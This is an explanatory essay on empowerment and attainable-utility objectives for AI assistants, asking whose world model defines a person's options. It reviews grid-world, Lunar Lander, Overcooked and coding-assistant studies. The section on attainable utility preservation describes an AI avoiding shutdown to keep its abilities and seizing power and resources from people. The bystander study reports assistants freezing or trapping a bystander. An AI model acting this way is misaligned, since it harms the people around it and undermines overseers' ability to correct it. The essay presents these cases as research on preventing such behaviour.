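# Whose world model defines another agent's options in empowerment-style objectives

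## What does it mean to count another agent's options?

Some proposed objectives for AI systems tell the AI to preserve or enlarge what another agent, usually a person, is able to do. The best-known measure of that ability is empowerment, which expresses in bits how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. An AI that pursues such an objective has to compute the number itself, and for that it needs a world model, meaning a representation of what state the world is in and what each action would lead to. The AI and the person may hold different world models of the same situation. The count can then change with whether the AI uses its own model, the person's, or the model of an imaginary person who is better informed. (Papers on the subject often call the two parties the robot and the human.)

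### Why count options at all

The more familiar plan for a helpful AI is to work out what the person wants and help with that. The usual formal model is the assistance game, a cooperative game in which the person and the AI share a reward function (a rule that scores what happens) that only the person knows at the start. The AI has to learn about it from the person's behaviour while acting.

Working out what someone wants is hard. People may pursue their goals badly, not know them, or change them, as Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. Instead of inferring a person's goals, an AI can make more futures reachable for them. The idea is that this should help whatever the person turns out to want, which *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes as intuitive.

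*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two plans in a small grid world. A simulated person walks straight towards a goal square but cannot move the heavy blocks in the way. An assistant can move the blocks, and it sees everything except which square is the goal. In the hardest layout, four blocks box the person in at the centre of the grid. An assistant that inferred the goal from a list of two candidates, one of them correct, succeeded in all 100 trials, and the person needed 2.57 steps on average. Success fell to 55 percent when the true goal was missing from the list, and to 50 percent when the list included every square. In the failed trials, the assistant puts a block on the true goal and the person waits next to it, which gives the assistant no new evidence. An assistant that increased the person's empowerment instead succeeded every time, at 4.8 steps on average. So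 goal inference does better when the list of goals is short and includes the true one, and much worse otherwise, at least for a simulated person this simple.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a coding assistant built on a language model. The assistant writes the predictable stretches of a program and stops where the programmer faces a real choice, without inferring what the program is for. In a study of eighteen people, participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78 percent of the time and accepted its suggestions 31 percent more often. The study is small, and a preference for an assistant is only indirect evidence that it gave anyone more options, but it shows that the approach has been tried outside toy grids.

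### From actions to bits

The definition uses s for the current state of the world, a for an action and s′ for the next state. The dynamics are the part of a world model that gives p(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In a goal-conditioned policy, these probabilities also depend on the goal the agent is pursuing.

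Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted a general drive that could guide an animal or a robot without a task-specific reward, and started from the observation that having more moves tends to be good. In the board game Othello, strategy improved when players started to value mobility, the number of moves open to them. But counting moves is generally too crude, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. Du and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a robot that can open four doors for a person. One door is too small for the person and two others lead to the same place, so opening all four gives the person no more places to go than opening the right two.

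Klyubin and colleagues dealt with both problems by treating action as communication. The agent's action is the signal it sends, and what happens next is the signal at the other end. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much the second signal reveals about the first:

I(A; S′ | s) = Σ p(a) p(s′ | s, a) log₂ [ p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s) ]

The sum runs over all actions and next states, and p(s′ | s) is the probability of s′ averaged over actions, weighted by p(a). Suppose there are four buttons and the agent presses each equally often. If each button lights its own lamp, the lamp shows which button was pressed, and the mutual information is 2 bits. If all four light the same lamp, it is 0. It is also 0 if every button lights a lamp chosen at random, even though which lamp lights varies.

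Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the greatest value that any choice of p(a) can produce, and empowerment is this capacity:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

The one-step form above keeps the idea of the original version, which uses a sequence of n actions and the agent's sensor reading n steps later. When nothing is random, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results, so eight results give 3 bits.

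The p(a) that achieves the maximum is used to score a state, not to predict what the agent will do. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) give the example of an agent that prefers to stand where it could jump off a cliff, because the jump is one more option, but never jumps. They also apply the measure to people, so that a robot can choose its actions to raise the capacity of the channel from a person's actions to that person's senses.

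Attainable utility is the expected return an agent could get from a state if it pursued a given reward function, so it measures ability in reward instead of bits. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalises an AI for actions that change attainable utilities.

### Where a model enters the count

Empowerment is a fact about the world if it is calculated from the true dynamics. In practice, someone has to supply the parts of the formula, and they may use a model to determine what each action would lead to, which action the person would choose, and which differences between outcomes count.

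The dynamics specify what each action would lead to. Salge and Polani assume for most of their paper that the agent already has a good enough predictive model, and then discuss what happens when it does not. Uncertainty about the result of an action lowers empowerment equally whether the world is noisy or the model is poor. They recount a case from a dungeon game in which Guckelsberger and colleagues gave a computer-controlled companion an empowerment objective. The companion's model treated every action of the human player as equally likely, including shooting the companion, so the companion kept out of the player's line of fire. When the designers changed the model to assume that the player would not shoot it, the companion became less inclined to flee, although the rules of the game were the same. When an AI counts a person's options, the dynamics must also include a forecast of the AI's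 own behaviour, since the result of the person's action may depend on what the AI does at the same moment.

The classic definition takes the maximum over every possible way of choosing, so it doesn't depend on which action the person would choose. Myers and colleagues replace this with effective empowerment, the mutual information under the person's actual policy. Suppose a person in front of two open doors always goes left. Classic empowerment is 1 bit, but effective empowerment at that moment is 0, because observing the outcome adds no information about a choice that was already certain. The change is practical, since an AI can observe how people do behave but has no samples of how a more capable person would. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) also models behaviour, but one goal at a time, for a measure called individual power that adds up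 a person's chances of attaining each of many possible goals.

Counting options also requires deciding which outcomes count as different. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. It does for someone who feels their hands move, but not for someone who looks only at the page. They add that a neurosurgeon might see that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, a kind of control the patient never perceives and so never suspects. They chose to count only what the agent itself can sense and to set aside any "god's eye view" of its influence. Much of the later work instead counts states of the world, as defined by the description the designer gave the AI. In Du and colleagues' grid, two outcomes differ if the person or any block ends up in a different place.

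When options are described in fine detail, the ones a person doesn't care about can outweigh everything they do care about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with four possible goals and seven switches that are irrelevant to all of them. Over three steps, the person has 9 bits of empowerment if an assistant frees the switches and blocks all four goals, but only about 3.7 bits if it freezes the switches and makes every goal attainable.

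### One door and 1,000 codes

A locked door illustrates the role of the dynamics. Its keypad accepts 1,000 three-digit codes, and only one, say 427, opens the door. A person must enter exactly one code, and the only outcomes counted are "open" and "shut".

| Model used for the count | What it gives for each code | Empowerment | What happens when the person tries to get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that knows the code | 427 opens the door, the other 999 leave it shut | 1 bit | Depends on what the person knows |
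| A person with no idea of the code | Every code opens it with chance 1/1,000 | 0 bits | The door opens one time in 1,000 |
| A person wrongly sure of 724 | 724 opens the door, the other 999 leave it shut | 1 bit | The door stays shut |
| A person who has learned the right code | 427 opens the door, the other 999 leave it shut | 1 bit | The door opens |

In the AI's model the code fixes the outcome completely, so the mutual information equals the uncertainty about whether the door will open. That uncertainty is greatest when the two outcomes are equally likely. The maximising p(a) therefore puts half its weight on 427 and spreads the other half over the remaining codes in any way, which gives exactly 1 bit. This result depends heavily on maximising over p(a). If the person instead presses a code at random, the mutual information in the same model is about 0.011 bits, which is roughly the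 value of effective empowerment.

For the person with no idea of the code, whatever they press has a 1/1,000 chance of opening the door. The outcome therefore carries no information about the action under any choice of p(a), and the capacity is 0. They may well believe that the door could open, but they have no way of making it more likely. Nothing about the lock is random, so the zero comes entirely from the person's uncertainty, which illustrates Salge and Polani's point about uncertain models.

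The 0 comes from averaging over the 1,000 possible codes before computing the capacity. If we instead compute the capacity separately for each code, we get 1 bit every time, so the average is 1 bit. But that figure describes a person who will find out the code before pressing anything. Klyubin and colleagues note that, in general, knowing the state of a channel (here, the code) can increase its capacity.

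The philosophy paper *Ability and possibility* (Schwarz, 2020) discusses a similar example, in which Maisy wants to open a safe but does not know the combination. Schwarz says that she can open it "effectively", because she can turn the dial to the right numbers and doing so would open the safe. She cannot open it "transparently", which would require (roughly) that she also know what she has to do. He thinks that ordinary talk uses both senses. People use the effective sense when they say that Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, since they do not mean that he can pick that exact time at will. The transparent sense matters for blame. If Maisy could prevent a tragedy by opening the safe, nobody would blame her for leaving it shut. The AI's 1 bit for the uninformed person corresponds to the effective sense, and the 0 in that person's own model reflects the lack of transparent ability.

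The person who is sure of 724 stays outside, even though their own model and the AI's model both give 1 bit. The models agree because empowerment depends only on whether different actions lead to different outcomes, not on which action leads to which outcome. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a related result about the information between a person's goal and the outcome. In their smallest example, an interface delivers the result the person intends 90 percent of the time. If the two results are swapped, the information stays at 0.9 bits but the success rate drops to zero.

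The AI's count has the same limitation. Its 1 bit describes the informed person's real option only if the AI is right about the code. An AI that is certain the code is 555 would also compute 1 bit, but the match with the informed person's count would be a coincidence, because the two would disagree about which button presses open the door. An AI with no idea of the code, if it averages over the possibilities as the uninformed person does, computes 0 bits for everyone, including someone who knows the code is 427.

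## Whose model do empowerment-based assistants use?

In the assistants described below, the dynamics always come from the AI or from a simulator that its designers gave it. In the rest of the calculation, some designs include the person's senses or habits, while others use random actions in place of the person's.

### The person's sensors, the robot's forward model

Salge and Polani consider a robot and a person who share an environment. Each has actuators, the means of acting on the environment, and sensors, the means of perceiving it. They define three quantities, each the capacity of a different channel:

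- Robot empowerment runs from the robot's actuators to the robot's sensors.
- Human empowerment runs from the person's actuators to the person's sensors.
- Human-to-robot transfer empowerment runs from the person's actuators to the robot's sensors.

The robot chooses its actions to keep these three numbers high. This is intended to make it roughly follow Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself. Injuring a person or standing in their way lowers human empowerment. A broken robot has no empowerment, so the robot has to avoid breaking down to keep its own empowerment high. Transfer empowerment matches obedience more loosely, since it only keeps the robot where the person's actions can affect it.

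In *Empowering robots for ethical behavior* (2017), a news article about the proposal, Polani says that the robot should see the world "through the eyes of the human". The formalism fits this description in one respect, because a change that the person cannot sense adds nothing to human empowerment. But the robot has to supply the model of the person's sensors, and the rest of the calculation doesn't use the person's view. Salge and Polani compute empowerment from what they call "objective" states of the world. They mention that one could instead use states built from an agent's own experience, but leave this aside for simplicity. The robot also supplies the predictive model, or forward model, which they assume to be good enough.

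Salge and Polani's laser example illustrates what this leaves out. A laser beam blocks a person's path, but a robot can safely block the beam with its body. They calculate the person's empowerment for every position the robot could take. It is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. It is low when the robot stands right beside the person and gets in the way, and it is the same for all positions far from both the person and the beam. The robot has an incentive to block the beam only when the person is close to it, because the calculation covers just a few steps ahead.

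Suppose, in a variation not in the paper, that the person hasn't noticed that the robot is blocking the beam. The person's sensors in this simulation register only the person's own position. The robot's count therefore stays the same, because the way through is physically open and the sensors would register the walk. But in the person's model, a step forward still ends at the laser. The robot has given them an effective ability, in Schwarz's sense, but perhaps not a transparent one. Telling the person that the beam is blocked would not raise the count.

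Transfer empowerment has the same gap. In one simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see them, which gives the person a lot of influence over where the robot goes. Salge and Polani note that transfer empowerment doesn't depend on which response the robot gives to each action, as long as it responds consistently. They expect people to learn how the robot responds and then use their movements as simple command gestures. The calculation doesn't include that learning, so transfer empowerment is as high on the first day, when the person doesn't know that stepping left will make the robot move left too, as it is after a month of practice.

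They acknowledge that the robot must distinguish the person from the surroundings, know which actions the person can take, and know how the person perceives the results. They think "plausible, if strongly abstracted" models of perception and action would be enough, but warn that the choice of sensors strongly affects which abilities the robot will protect. For example, a person modelled as sensing only position has no empowerment from being able to change the view.

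*Empowerment – an Introduction*, a 2013 survey by Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Polani, says that much of the earlier work assumed an accurate forward model, and that the quality of the model affects the empowerment an agent computes. This concerns error in the agent's own model. A further problem arises when a person acts on a different model from the robot's, and making the robot's model more accurate does not remove it.

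### The companion that was afraid of the player

The dungeon-game companion that kept out of the player's line of fire comes from Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016). The companion is an NPC, or non-player character, meaning that the computer controls it. It maximised a weighted sum of its own empowerment, the player's empowerment, and the transfer empowerment from its actions to the player's senses. The last term got the companion to follow the player into narrow corridors. These corridors lower a character's empowerment, so a companion that maximised only its own would not enter them to follow the player.

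In Quanta Magazine's interview *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, Salge says the designers first assumed that the player acts at random because this was an easy place to start. The companion looked two or three actions ahead, and in effect it was planning around someone who was "kind of a psychopath". The designers then switched to what they called a trust assumption, under which the player never chooses an action that would remove the companion's own empowerment.

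The repair is good evidence that an assistant's behaviour can depend on how it models the person, but weaker evidence on whose model to use. The dynamics were the rules of the game both before and after the repair. The designers stipulated the new forecast of the player without asking players what they believed or measuring what they did. The trouble also came from the term for the companion's own empowerment, which collapses if the player shoots it, and not from the count of the player's options.

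A second failure in the same game did concern the player's options. A player with ten health points could lose eight or nine of them without the companion reacting, and the companion sometimes shot the player itself. The companion's model of the game's dynamics was correct, since a character with one health point could move and fight as well as a character with ten. The lost points made no difference over two or three actions, but players also care about the next fight. The designers fixed the problem by making lost health reduce what a character could do, and Salge adds that a longer look-ahead would also have worked. So a model can be accurate about every step and still give a count of options that the person would reject, because the count covers too short a period.

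*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) reverses the objective to produce an enemy that minimises the player's empowerment. The enemy works out what the player will be able to do after each of its own possible moves, again treating the player's choices as equally likely. This may be a reasonable simplification for an enemy, because blocking real exits makes the game harder whether or not the player has found them. However, the enemy will also put effort into blocking exits that the player would never have used.

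### Random moves in place of a person

Four later systems take the idea to other tasks, and they make different choices about all three parts of the calculation.

| System | Dynamics | How the person behaves in the calculation | Which outcomes count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, grid world | Simulated grid | Random moves into free squares | Positions of the person and the blocks |
| Du and colleagues, landing game | Simulated physics of the game | Random thruster commands | Final positions of the lander |
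| Myers and colleagues | Learned from experience in the environment | As the person really behaves | Future states, in a learned representation |
| Ellis and colleagues | Text added to a document | As a language model predicts | Program text |
| *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* | Simulated grid | Sampled moves, with any bystander moving at random | States of the grid three steps later |

Du and colleagues add a term for the person's empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward, and they describe this term as the assistant's own estimate. In the grid world with the heavy blocks, the assistant samples 1,000 random trajectories and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements of the person and the blocks. It assumes only that the person can step into any free square next to them. Like classic empowerment, this method ignores what the person is likely to do. Heitzig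 and Potham object to this, saying that channel capacity takes no account of bounded rationality (the limits on what people know and can work out) or of whether people attain their goals.

The grid experiment can't settle that objection because the simulated person has no relevant limits. They see the grid, head for the goal, and land where they expect with each step. Counting options in the person's model would have given much the same result as counting them in the assistant's.

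Arrangements can't be counted when positions vary continuously, so Du and colleagues use a fast but rough stand-in for empowerment, the variance of the final states across a handful of random trajectories. With four blocks around the person, the stand-in raised the average number of steps to the goal from 4.8 to 6.71. With two blocks trapping the person in a corner, the average rose from 5.24 to 8.79 and one trial in a hundred failed. Outcomes can vary widely without the person controlling them. For example, four buttons that each light a random lamp produce plenty of variation but 0 bits of empowerment. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the stand-in assumes equal noise in every state.

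They then tried it with real people in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. A software copilot could change the player's commands. It received the lander's position and motion and the player's last 20 commands, but not the landing site. One version of the copilot learned only from the game's reward for landing. The other also received a bonus, computed by running ten random trajectories from each state and taking the variance of where the lander ended up.

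After 25 practice rounds, twenty participants each played 50 rounds with each copilot. They were not told how the copilots differed, and the order varied between participants. They landed successfully 17 percent of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33 percent with the one that had the bonus, a highly significant difference. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They reported more control over the lander with it (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. In their comments, participants described a steadier lander and less command of the side thrusters. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered.

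The bonus helped people land more often, even though it counts their options without considering what they believe. Lunar Lander would be a good test of whether those beliefs matter, since new players find its physics very hard and separate research has used the game to estimate what a player believes about the dynamics. But this experiment only compared having a bonus with having none. A steadier lander gives the pilot more options in the simulator and probably also behaves more as the pilot expects, so either effect could explain the extra landings.

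In tests with simulated pilots, Du and colleagues varied the pilot instead. They built four flawed pilots and paired each with the best copilot of each kind. In every case, they calculated the empowerment bonus from random trajectories.

| Simulated pilot | Landings without the bonus | Landings with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a wrong action 30 percent of the time | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Steers sideways but never uses the main thruster | 2.8% | 10.8% |
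| Does nothing | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Repeats its last action 85 percent of the time | 38.4% | 37.3% |

The same count helped the first pilot enormously but didn't help the last one. How much it helps therefore depends on the pilot's habits, which it leaves out. That is a reason to try including those habits, though doing so might not help.

### Learning from what the person does

Myers and colleagues replace the classic empowerment measure with effective empowerment, which depends on the person's actual policy. The assistant doesn't know that policy, so it learns from recorded play which futures tend to follow which actions.

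It learns three representations, each a list of numbers produced by a neural network. The first, φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ), encodes the current state together with the assistant's action and the person's action. The second, φ′(s, aᴿ), leaves out the person's action. The third, ψ(s⁺), encodes a state that occurred some random number of steps later, with near futures more likely than distant ones. Training pushes the first two to match the ψ of the future that really followed, and not the ψ of futures taken from other moments. Once training has converged, the difference between the two matches approximates a log probability ratio:

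[φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ) − φ′(s, aᴿ)] · ψ(s⁺) ≈ log [ p(s⁺ | s, aᴴ) / p(s⁺ | s) ] + constant

The assistant receives the left-hand side as its reward, which is high when knowing the person's action makes the future that followed much easier to predict. Averaged over many moments, the ratio on the right is the mutual information between the person's action and the future. The constant doesn't change which assistant policy is best.

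The assistant has no simulator here, so it uses the dynamics of the real environment as far as it has learned them. The person's beliefs enter through their actions. Suppose a person wants the locked door, whose code is 427, to open half the time, and presses 111 whenever they want it to stay shut. If they know the code, they press 427 or 111 equally often, the door opens or stays shut accordingly, and effective empowerment is 1 bit. If they are wrongly sure the code is 724, they press 724 or 111, the door stays shut either way, and effective empowerment is 0. Classic empowerment, computed in the AI's model, is 1 bit in both cases. Using actual behaviour can therefore reveal a false belief, provided that the person's wishes vary enough to make them try different things. Someone who wants to get in every time scores 0 whether or not they know the code.

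Myers and colleagues did not study cases like this. In their setting, the person and the assistant share one description of the state and have no separate observations, so neither can know a fact that the other doesn't. They list this as a limitation and plan tests in which the assistant sees only part of the person's situation.

They do prove a link between effective empowerment and how well the person fares. For a long enough horizon,

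√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × (the person's average return)

where e is the constant 2.718… and β measures how reliably the person picks better actions over worse ones. A high effective empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average return. The proof assumes that the person's possible reward functions are spread evenly over all states, that every state is reachable in the long run, and that the person is Boltzmann-rational. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses an action more often the higher its expected return, with the probability growing exponentially. In the usual version of this assumption the returns are the true ones. That allows for a careless person, who sometimes presses the wrong button, but not for a misinformed one, who presses the wrong button every time because they think it's right.

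In a grid with two blocks, the new method did as well as Du and colleagues' method but learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, the new method did far better, and the older one did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The second test used Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players have to pass ingredients and dishes around a kitchen. The simulated cook was a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour, a technique called behavioural cloning.

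| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Inferring the cook's reward | Method of Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The gap in the third column can't be attributed solely to modelling the person as random, because the two methods also differ in how they estimate empowerment, how far ahead they look and how they represent outcomes. Myers and colleagues attribute the gap to the older method's trouble with large state spaces. They did not test real people, so their experiments had little chance of revealing misunderstandings that would make the person's model differ from the assistant's.

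### When a language model decides what counts as a choice

Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant has to stop where the programmer faces a decision. It recognises these points using a language model's ability to predict the programmer's text.

The training examples come from finished programs. The researchers cut a program at a random point and ask a language model how probable the following text is, one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole continuation, which falls as the continuation gets longer. They keep the longest continuation for which

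−log₂ p(continuation | program so far) < η

This is the same as requiring a likelihood above 2^(−η). They then train the assistant to produce that continuation and stop.

If the next four tokens have probabilities 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50, the running products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.42. Ellis and colleagues report most of their simulated results with η = 0.32, which sets the cut-off at about 0.80, so the assistant would learn to stop after the third token. They used η = 4 for the study with real programmers, which lowers the cut-off to about 0.06, so all four tokens would pass.

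The mutual information between the programmer's next token and the later text can't be greater than the entropy of that token, which is its average unpredictability in bits. A predictable token therefore carries little effective empowerment, and the programmer loses little if the assistant writes it. However, a token such as a variable's name may be hard to predict and still make no difference to what the program does. The calculation still treats it as a choice because the outcomes are stretches of text, not the behaviour of the finished program.

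The dynamics hardly matter here, since accepting a suggestion just adds it to the document, but the choice of predictor does. Ellis and colleagues use the assistant's own language model as it was before training, and they deliberately don't show it the problem that the program is supposed to solve. This model's predictions determine what counts as a choice, and the programmer, who knows the problem, may see the choices in different places. If the problem requires a loop to skip the first item, the programmer may consider that settled, while the model gives it a low probability and so marks a decision. At another point, nearly all programs may continue in the same way, so the model marks no decision even though this programmer was about to do something unusual.

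Even the "human" text in the training data came from a language model, Gemma-3-27B-it. It consists of the model's solutions to 4,138 programming-contest questions, and the researchers kept solutions that failed their tests.

Eighteen people then compared the trained assistant with a baseline, the same language model without that training and limited to 20-token suggestions. Each person worked on one of two Python problems, first for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each assistant. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. Seventy-eight percent preferred the trained assistant, a statistically significant result (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.08 percent of its suggestions, against 6.18 percent for the baseline, a relative improvement of 31 percent. They later deleted 9.56 accepted characters per suggestion, against 12.91 for the baseline. Sixty-one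 percent found the trained assistant's suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be due to chance.

The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were roughly half as long. People may simply have liked being interrupted less. That would still count in favour of the method, but it wouldn't show that the assistant had stopped at the points where they felt they had a choice.

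Ellis and colleagues report that, in tests with simulated programmers, their assistant raised the success rate on hard coding problems by an average of 192 percent over a baseline with ordinary supervised training. The closest match to that figure in their detailed results comes from a test in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct simulated the programmer and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct assisted. The share of problems solved rose from 9.7 percent with the supervised baseline to 28.2 percent with their assistant. However, the untrained assistant reached 17.0 percent, so the gain over the best alternative was 66 percent. Across the six pairings of programmer and assistant, that gain ranged from 10 to 151 percent, and the smallest was within the margin of error.

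These results support training an assistant to stop early. They provide little evidence about whose predictions should decide where to stop, because the predictor in every run was the untrained assistant, which did not see the problem statement. Showing it the problem statement and changing nothing else would bring its information closer to the programmer's, but Ellis and colleagues don't report that comparison.

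### A bystander who moves at random

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Claire Yang and colleagues study what happens to someone the assistant is not trying to help. Their grid world contains a user, a bystander and an assistant. The assistant either maximises the user's effective empowerment, looking three steps ahead, or infers the user's goal and helps with that. They compute the bystander's empowerment separately, and they say the assistant disempowers the bystander if this number is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. They generate 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability.

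| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered, empowerment objective | Bystander disempowered, goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants harmed the bystander by pushing boxes towards the bystander's goal and then standing on that goal. Others left a bystander trapped in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there and freeing the bystander did not benefit the user.

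The gap in the last row comes closest to addressing the question of models. Yang and colleagues explain it partly by how the assistant models the bystander. Under the empowerment objective, the assistant simulates futures in which the bystander moves at random. They argue that it therefore anticipates the bystander's movements and has less reason to stop them. Under goal inference, the assistant treats those movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal, and freezing the bystander removes the noise.

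This explanation is plausible but uncertain. Salge and Polani found that an unpredictable neighbour usually lowers an agent's empowerment, because the results of the agent's actions become harder to predict. By that reasoning, modelling a bystander as random should give the assistant more reason to freeze them, at least when they might get in the user's way. The two columns also differ in the whole objective, not just in the model of the bystander. To isolate the model's effect, the researchers would have to keep the empowerment objective and model the bystander as heading for a goal, which is how the bystander actually behaves in these grids.

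In a preliminary experiment, Yang and colleagues added the bystander's empowerment to the objective with equal weight. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user collected less reward. They also point out that such an assistant has to know which actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders. It would need a model of each bystander as well as of its user.

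### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares counting options in the AI's model with counting them in the person's model while keeping the task, the person and the objective the same.

Salge and Polani come closest, in a simulation of a robot near a person and some obstacles. A safety system turns the robot off if the person comes too close. They predict the person's next three steps from 2,000 random trajectories and map the robot's empowerment at every position. They then change only the forecast, using a more accurate one in which the person is heading for the upper left. The area where the robot has no empowerment moves with the forecast, and the contrast between good and bad positions becomes sharper. The comparison is well controlled, but both forecasts are the robot's, both concern what the person will do rather than what the person believes, and the map shows the robot's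 own empowerment.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also use well-controlled random environments, but they vary the measure. They score the same situations by empowerment, by individual power and by how much the outcome reveals about the person's goal, and find that the three agree on the best state about half the time. Empowerment does not depend on how the person behaves, while the other two scores use the same model of the person's behaviour. They note that their results about goals carry over to a real person only as far as that model is accurate.

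The missing experiment would not be hard to run in simulation. It could use the grid with the heavy blocks and a simulated person who wrongly believes that one open square is impassable. One assistant would count the person's options using the true dynamics, and another would use the dynamics the person believes in, with the same formula and number of samples. The researchers could then compare how often the person reached the goal with each assistant.

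## Whose abilities does attainable utility preservation protect?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) counts the AI's own abilities, whereas the assistants in the last section count the person's options, though mostly in the AI's model. AUP is meant to stop an AI from doing lasting damage while it pursues a badly written reward function. Heitzig and Potham note that impact measures like this one work "from the agent's perspective rather than measuring human capability".

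### How the penalty works

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, treat the writing of a reward function as a repeated game. (The paper was a preprint in 2019 and a conference paper in 2020.) The designers give the AI a reward function, see what goes wrong and correct it. But a correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken the expensive equipment. So the designers also supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and the AI pays a penalty for changing how well it could pursue them:

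PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

As before, s is a state and a is an action, while ∅ stands for the no-op, which means doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the AI could expect if it took action a now and from then on did as well as possible by the i-th auxiliary reward. The sum runs over all the auxiliary rewards. The AI then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

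where R is the reward for its actual task and λ sets how cautious it is. SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the penalty is roughly the fraction of its total ability that the action changes.

The absolute value bars in the formula make gains count as much as losses, even though nobody minds if the AI gets better at the right task. Penalizing gains matters when the AI is about to be shut down. An AI that has been switched off can't earn any reward, so avoiding the shutdown raises its attainable utilities compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this.

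Comparing each action with doing nothing at the current step also matters. If the AI instead compared the world with how it would have been had it never acted, it might rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to be smashed. If it compared the world with the starting state, it might interfere with changes that were going to happen anyway.

The AI learns the Q-values by trial and error. After each step, it moves Qᵢ(s, a) towards

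Rᵢ(s, a) + γ × max over a′ of Qᵢ(s′, a′)

where γ discounts later rewards and s′ is the state the AI has just landed in. The maximum runs over the AI's own actions. The dynamics are those the AI has experienced, with any people included as part of the environment. Some versions also plan several steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment, but they too plan with the AI's actions. The calculation has no place for what a person can do, or for what they think they can do.

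### A door that only the AI can open

Suppose the AI and a person are in a corridor next to an open kitchen door. The AI can turn the handle and the person can't, perhaps because of arthritis. Opening or shutting the door takes the AI one step, and walking through takes either of them one step. One auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step spent in the kitchen, and another gives 1 for every step spent in the corridor. With γ = 0.996, the default in the paper's experiments, receiving 1 at every step forever has a discounted value of 250.

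If the AI does nothing now, it can be in the kitchen two steps from now. If it shuts the door, it needs three. The table gives the attainable utility of being in the kitchen for the AI and for the person, assuming the AI doesn't reopen the door for the person.

| Who wants to be in the kitchen | Door left open | Door shut | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 248.0 | 247.0 | 1.0 |
| The person | 248.0 | 0 | 248.0 |

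The corridor reward is worth 250 to both of them either way. With λ at the paper's default of 0.67, the AI's penalty for shutting the door is about 0.0013, where finishing the task earns 1, so it will shut the door for almost any benefit, such as keeping out a draught. If the same formula included the person's abilities, the penalty would be about 0.33, 250 times as large.

Adding auxiliary rewards about the person doesn't help. Suppose one of them is high when the person is in the kitchen. The AI can still bring that about by opening the door and letting them walk in, so shutting the door sets it back only a step or so, as before. The formula can also wrongly penalize the AI for helping the person. If the AI hands the person its only key, its own abilities fall and it is penalized, even though the person has gained something.

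### Why the two might move together

The case for AUP rests on the ability to achieve one goal tending to go with the ability to achieve others. This correlation is between goals, not between agents. Spilled paint, for example, gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor. So an AI that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably also stay able to pursue the correct one, even if nobody has written it down, though *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) calls this a "hope".

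The door passes this test because, once the designers have corrected the AI, it can open the door as easily as before. AUP has preserved the AI's ability to give the person what they want, but the person is stuck in the corridor until the correction comes.

A better argument links the AI's abilities to people's. Turner argues in his thesis that most goals are easier to achieve with more power and resources, and that an AI with the wrong goal would take them from people. The AI's attainable utilities would then rise as people's fell, and AUP would penalise the rise. I think this is the most convincing reason to score the AI's own abilities, but it covers only harms that make the AI more capable, and shutting the door doesn't make it more capable.

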